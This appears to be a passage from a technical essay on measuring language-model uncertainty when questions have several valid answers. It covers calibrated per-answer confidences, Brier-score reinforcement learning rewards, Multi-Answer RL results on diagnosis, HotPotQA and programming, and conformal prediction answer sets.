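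Expert answers also have to be independent. Suppose X and Y are equally common right answers, but half the time the second expert copies the first. X then appears twice in 37.5% of pairs instead of 25%, and $p(X,X)-p(X)^2$ is 0.125. A model that learned these pairs perfectly would seem to lack knowledge, although both answers are right. Web pages that copy from one another could have the same effect. If an interviewer instead asks for a second, different answer, X never appears twice and the difference falls to −0.25, which is impossible for independent answers.

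An easier way to try the idea is to use an existing question set. A developer could draw two answers at random from each of MACE's lists of right answers, allowing the same one to come up twice. Each right answer would be equally likely, so the model would no longer need to learn which ones people mention most. The two answers would always match for a question with one right answer, and would match a quarter of the time for a question with four. The guarantee would cover only questions similar to those in the training set, which leaves out advice and stories.

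## Can a model give a list of answers with a confidence in each?

A model can also list several answers and state its confidence in each. This needs no separate judge. For a question with three right answers, the model could in principle give all three at 95% confidence each, instead of one at 33%. Which figure is right depends on whether the answers are mutually exclusive.

### Rival and compatible answers

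Answers are rivals if at most one can be right, and compatible if several can be right together. Red, yellow and blue, the primary colours of traditional painting, can be either, depending on the question. If a user asks for a primary colour, all three are right, and a well-informed model should be nearly certain of each. If the user has secretly picked one of the three and asks which, the model can only guess, and each colour has a one-in-three chance.

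| | "Name a primary colour" | "Which primary colour did I pick?" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that give each colour | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that each colour is right | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total of the three chances | 3 | 1 |

The model's answer distribution is the same for both questions, so repeated sampling can't distinguish them, but a list of answers with a confidence in each can. If the confidences are calibrated, their total equals, on average, the number of right answers on the list. That total can't exceed 1 if only one answer can be right, but it can be as high as the length of the list if they can all be right.

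If a model answers the first question by giving each colour a confidence of 1/3, those numbers reflect how often it outputs each colour, not how likely each is to be correct.

### Stated confidence in MACE

This confusion probably explains one of the largest drops in the MACE results. Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3.1-70B to state its confidence in two formats. When the model gave a single answer, its confidence barely changed with the number of right answers (see the earlier table). When it listed its top few answers with a confidence in each, the highest confidence on the list fell from 81.9% on questions with one right answer to 56.9% on those with six. In the prompt, the researchers asked how certain the model was that each answer was correct. They didn't ask for the figures to add up to 100% or mention that several answers might be right.

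Accuracy rose over the same questions, so declining knowledge is a poor explanation for the fall in confidence. More likely, the model treated compatible answers as if only one could be correct and divided its confidence among them. It can't have divided it evenly, because six equal shares of 100% would be about 17% each. Wang and colleagues don't report the totals, which would show directly whether the model kept them near 100%.

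On questions with six right answers, the model's average confidence of 56.9% is close to its accuracy of 61.7% only by coincidence. The model was far too confident on questions with one right answer, and its confidence fell below its accuracy as the number of right answers grew. This helps explain why the confidence score ranked answers no better than chance on the mixed questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

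If prompting doesn't produce usable confidences, training might. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and changed the reward to

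$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the model does best by stating $q = p$, and its average reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. A model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

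On questions about supplied paragraphs, the method cut Qwen2.5-7B's average calibration error from 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%.

Damani and colleagues also ran a consistency check. They collected several answers to each question, averaged the confidence attached to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. For mutually exclusive answers, the total should be at most 1. It stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but often exceeded 1 on other kinds, so the model was still too confident there. The check makes sense only when the answers are mutually exclusive. The request for a primary colour has three correct answers, each of which deserves a confidence of 1, so a total of 3 would be correct.

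### Multi-Answer RL

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extend this reward to lists, a method they call Multi-Answer RL. The model reasons once and then writes $K$ different answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with confidences $q_1, \dots, q_K$. If $c_i$ is 1 when answer $a_i$ is valid and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

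The first part counts the valid answers on the list. The second is the multi-answer Brier score, which averages the penalty over the answers. A list that repeats an answer gets no reward, so the model can't gain by listing "red" three times.

When a model is asked to name a primary colour, listing all three with full confidence earns a reward of 3. The same list with confidences of 1/3 earns 2.56, so the reward favours high confidence in several compatible answers. In general, the model does best by listing the $K$ answers most likely to be valid and stating the true chance of each. It has to fill the list even when it has fewer than $K$ good candidates, but a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 doesn't reduce the reward.

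A user may also want the chance that the list contains at least one valid answer. Puri and colleagues calculate this set confidence in two ways:

$$q_{\text{set}} = \sum_i q_i \ \text{ (rival answers)} \qquad q_{\text{set}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i) \ \text{ (several valid answers)}$$

For the secretly picked colour, the sum correctly gives 1, while the product formula would give 0.70. For the request to name any primary colour, the sum would give an impossible 3. The confidences alone don't show which kind of question the software is dealing with, so it has to be told.

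The product formula also assumes that the answers are right or wrong independently. Three answers at 0.5 each give a set confidence of 0.875. But if all three rest on the same reading of a symptom, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that at least one is right is then 0.5.

### What list training changed

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks, with $K = 3$. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history and lists diagnoses worth considering, and several can count as correct for each patient. HotPotQA-Modified contains questions that require facts from two paragraphs, but one or both of those paragraphs are missing. Each question has one right answer, so at most one candidate can be correct. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, where many programs can pass the tests.

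They compared the list-trained model with one trained in the ordinary way to give a single answer. They either ran this second model three times or asked it for a list. The table gives the results without the confidence term in the reward. "First answer" is the accuracy of the first item on a list, or of one of the three runs picked at random.

| Task | Method | Coverage | First answer | Tokens |
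|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, three runs | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Single-answer training, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Diagnosis | List training | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Single-answer training, three runs | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1,466 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Single-answer training, asked for a list | 0.23 | 0.17 | 551 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | List training | 0.27 | 0.19 | 544 |
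| Programming | Single-answer training, three runs | 0.98 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Programming | Single-answer training, asked for a list | 0.95 | 0.35 | 695 |
| Programming | List training | 1.35 | 0.49 | 235 |

List training gave the best coverage on every task and used the fewest tokens, because the model reasons once instead of three times. On diagnosis, however, its first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. The single-answer model's accuracy fell by the same amount when it was asked for a list, so the drop seems to come from the format rather than the training. The single-answer model is better for a user who will act on one diagnosis, while a doctor who will check several may prefer the list.

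The coverage figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the levels. The paper defines coverage as the share of listed answers that are right, but the results table labels it the average number correct, and one value is 1.35, which is too high for a share. The diagnosis figure also seems more likely to be an average number. If 79% of the listed diagnoses were right but only 42% of the first ones, the other two would have to be right about 97% of the time. But an appendix on lists of different lengths gives figures that look like shares.

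### Confidences that add up to one

Adding the confidence term improved calibration, though by very different amounts. The table gives the average calibration error, where 0 is perfect:

| Task | First answer, single-answer training with confidence term | First answer, list training without the term | First answer, list training with the term | Whole list, without the term | Whole list, with the term |
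|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

On diagnosis, the error for the whole list fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On HotPotQA-Modified it hardly fell, and the error in the first answer's confidence was much higher than after single-answer training (0.31 against 0.13).

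Puri and colleagues trace this to a habit of making the confidences on a list add up to 1. With the key paragraphs missing, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so a well-calibrated total would usually have been far below 1. On this task, the reward cancelled the points for totals above 1 but accepted any lower total, yet the model still didn't learn to go low enough. If the 30% figure and the error of 0.44 come from the same questions, though, the average total was at most about 0.74, so the model can't have made every list add up to 1.

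The same habit appears in the diagnosis examples, where the reward did not limit the total. For a patient who was coughing up blood, the model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. The answer key accepted nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. One reason may be that diagnoses are alternative explanations for a patient's illness, even though several can belong on the list of conditions to investigate. The model seems to have estimated how likely the patient was to have each condition, while the answer key marks which conditions are worth considering.

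If the confidences in each list usually add up to about 1, the average confidence is about a third. The calibration error over all the listed diagnoses was 0.04, so roughly a third of them, or about one per list, must have counted as right. A total of 1 is then close to correct, and the confidences can be well calibrated on average whether or not the model has learned that several answers can be valid. A better test would use questions like those in MACE, where a well-informed model could list four or six right answers and the correct total would be well above 1.

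### How reinforcement learning narrows the answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for varying its answers. Suppose three rival answers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$), while one that always gives the most likely one is right 50% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single answer.

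When several correct answers are compatible, training pushes the model towards a single answer less strongly, but nothing opposes that push. A model that always says "red" earns the same reward as one that alternates among the three primary colours. If the model favours one answer early on, it can come to give that answer more and more often, because it samples the answer more and training reinforces what it samples. If the answer key lists only one of the valid answers, training actively suppresses the rest.

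Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model by running the single-answer model 30 times and the list-trained model ten times, with three diagnoses per list. Across 5,000 patients, the single-answer model gave about four different diagnoses per patient on average, and the list-trained model gave about eight. The lists also contained more distinct correct diagnoses, so the extra diagnoses weren't all wrong.

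Part of this gap comes from the format, because each list had to contain three different answers. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses Qwen3-8B would have given before any of this training. But Puri and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed a model's range of solutions, so that it did better than the original model on one try but worse when allowed many.

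The count of different programs is less convincing. One task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The single-answer model wrote essentially the same line three times. The list-trained model offered three programs that counted as different, but two use the same method and differ only in which intermediate values they store. The other repeatedly divides by ten and treats zero as having no digits, so it would wrongly report that 0 and 7 have different numbers of digits.

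Training that narrows a model's answers affects every score based on agreement. Suppose a model names each primary colour equally often until training makes it always say "red". Its entropy falls from 1.10 to 0 and its response consistency rises from 0.33 to 1, although it has learned nothing about colours. If it also always says "red" when asked which colour the user picked, its consistency is 1, but its chance of being right is still one in three. Low variation in answers to a multi-answer question may therefore reflect how a developer trained the model, as Llama 4's hundred articles about Stephen Hawking suggested.

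### Answer sets with a guarantee

Multi-Answer RL fixes the length of the list and promises nothing about what it contains. Conformal prediction works the other way round. It lets the length vary and uses questions with known answers to control how often the set misses. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, adapted it to generated text, where nobody can go through every possible answer. Their software builds a set as follows:

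1. It samples an answer from the model.
2. It rejects the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds it.
3. It stops if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. If not, it samples again.

Quality, similarity and stopping each have a threshold. The developer chooses the three thresholds with a calibration set, a collection of questions for which some test $A(y)$ can decide whether an answer $y$ is acceptable. The guarantee for the resulting set $C$ on a new question is

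$$P\Big(P\big(\exists\, y \in C : A(y) = 1 \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the developer can be 95% sure that, under the chosen thresholds, at least 90% of future sets will contain an acceptable answer.

Suppose one choice of thresholds misses on 4 of 100 calibration questions. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would miss four or fewer only 2.4% of the time, so the choice passes. It would miss five or fewer 5.8% of the time, so a choice with five misses fails. The requirement is stricter when the developer tries many choices, because one might pass by luck. If none passes, the method abstains.

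Quach and colleagues tested this on trivia, news summaries and reports on chest X-rays, and the average miss rate never exceeded the target. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being well calibrated, but it does require that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions and that the test for acceptable answers is sound. It also holds only on average. If sets succeed on 99% of single-answer questions and 81% of multi-answer ones, they meet a 90% target when the two kinds are equally common, but would miss it if multi-answer questions became more frequent.

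### When no sampled answer is right

A set built from samples can't contain an answer the model never gave. If each run has a 50% chance of producing an acceptable answer, four runs are enough to include one at least 90% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it takes 22 runs, which is over the limit of 20.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the resulting floor on the miss rate in advance. If none of the samples is right for 200 of 999 calibration questions, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below about 20%. In tests on five models and six question sets, the miss rate generally stayed within targets above the floor and exceeded targets below it. Taking more samples lowered the floor, but by less and less. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration questions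 and the new one carries no information. This is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source.

*MiRD* (2026) separates two ways a set of answers can miss. Either the model never sampled a valid answer, or it sampled one and the filter removed it. If the first happens on 10% of questions and the second on 5% of the rest, the total miss rate is 14.5%, and loosening the filter can reduce only the 4.5 percentage points that come from the second.

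A set of sampled answers can't contain the reference answer if none of the samples match it, and this can happen on most questions. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, aimed for answer sets that contain the reference answer 90% of the time. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the answer sets from Qwen3-8B contained it 36.7% of the time, exactly the share of questions for which at least one of the 50 sampled answers matched. Across all six question sets, using a model four times the size raised the share of questions with a match only from 61.1% to 66.0%.

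### One valid answer or all of them

Quach and colleagues guarantee that a set contains at least one acceptable answer. A user who wants every valid answer, or a set free of wrong ones, needs a different promise. For the request to name a primary colour, the three requirements come apart like this:

| Set | At least one valid answer | All valid answers | Only valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | No | Yes |
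| Red, purple | Yes | No | No |
| Red, yellow, blue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red, yellow, blue, green | Yes | Yes | No |

Quach and colleagues apply a version of the last requirement to the parts of long answers. Their method selects sentences from the sampled reports or summaries and limits how often the selection includes any wrong one. Selecting nothing would always meet that limit, so they choose the threshold that keeps the most sentences on average within it.

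A promise to include all the valid answers would require calibration questions with complete answer lists, such as those in MACE, and a set that left out even one valid answer would count as a miss. Finding every valid answer by sampling is much harder than finding one. Suppose a model gives six valid answers equally often and never makes a mistake. One run always produces a valid answer, but 20 runs produce all six only about 85% of the time.

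The answer key can unintentionally change what a 90% target guarantees. Suppose the calibration data record only one valid answer per question, picked at random, and a set counts as a success only if it contains that answer. A set containing only "red" would then succeed a third of the time, and the thresholds would have to loosen until most sets held nearly all the valid answers. The same 90% target therefore leads to short sets under one answer key and long sets under another.

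### What a large set means

Researchers often use the size of a conformal set to measure a model's uncertainty. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that better models reach the same coverage with smaller sets, and cites this as support for measuring uncertainty by set size. That is reasonable when only one option is right, because every extra option is then a wrong answer the method couldn't rule out. Li and colleagues also call average set size a useful signal of model uncertainty, but they note that sets grow when the input is ambiguous or the task is open-ended.

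When a question has several correct answers, the size of a model's answer set, like entropy, can reflect either the number of correct answers or the model's uncertainty. In the fire-triangle example, the informed model's set (heat, fuel and oxygen) is the same size as the guessing model's (smoke, wind and ash). A calibrated confidence for each answer would distinguish the two sets, because the informed model could give each of its answers 0.95 and the guessing model could give each of its answers 0.05.

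The rule for when to stop sampling also affects the size of the set. Quach and colleagues tested one rule that stops when the probability of the best single answer passes a threshold, and another that stops when the probabilities in the set add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a model gives each of three valid answers 30% of the time, and the threshold is 0.5. Ignoring the adjustment for length that the real scores include, the first rule runs to the limit of 20 samples, because no answer's probability exceeds 0.3. The second stops after two different answers, whose probabilities add up to 0.6. On trivia, both rules produced sets less than half as large as those from taking a fixed number of samples. But trivia questions rarely have several valid answers, so this result is little evidence of which rule suits questions that do.

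Azizi tries to separate the two meanings by accounting for ambiguity when building the set. The example is the capital of South Africa, which has three valid answers because each branch of government has its own seat. The model writes five clarified versions of a question and answers each ten times. As in the clarification methods described earlier, variation in answers between versions counts as ambiguity, and variation among answers to the same version counts as ignorance. The method weights the two differently to determine how many answers to include.

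The weighting made almost no difference, with sets averaging about 2.21 members whether or not ignorance counted. The ambiguity part was also poor at identifying questions that people had labelled ambiguous, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.63. Set size also did not reliably increase with ambiguity. Qwen3-8B's sets averaged 1.82 members on TriviaQA but exactly 1 on a collection of deliberately ambiguous instructions.
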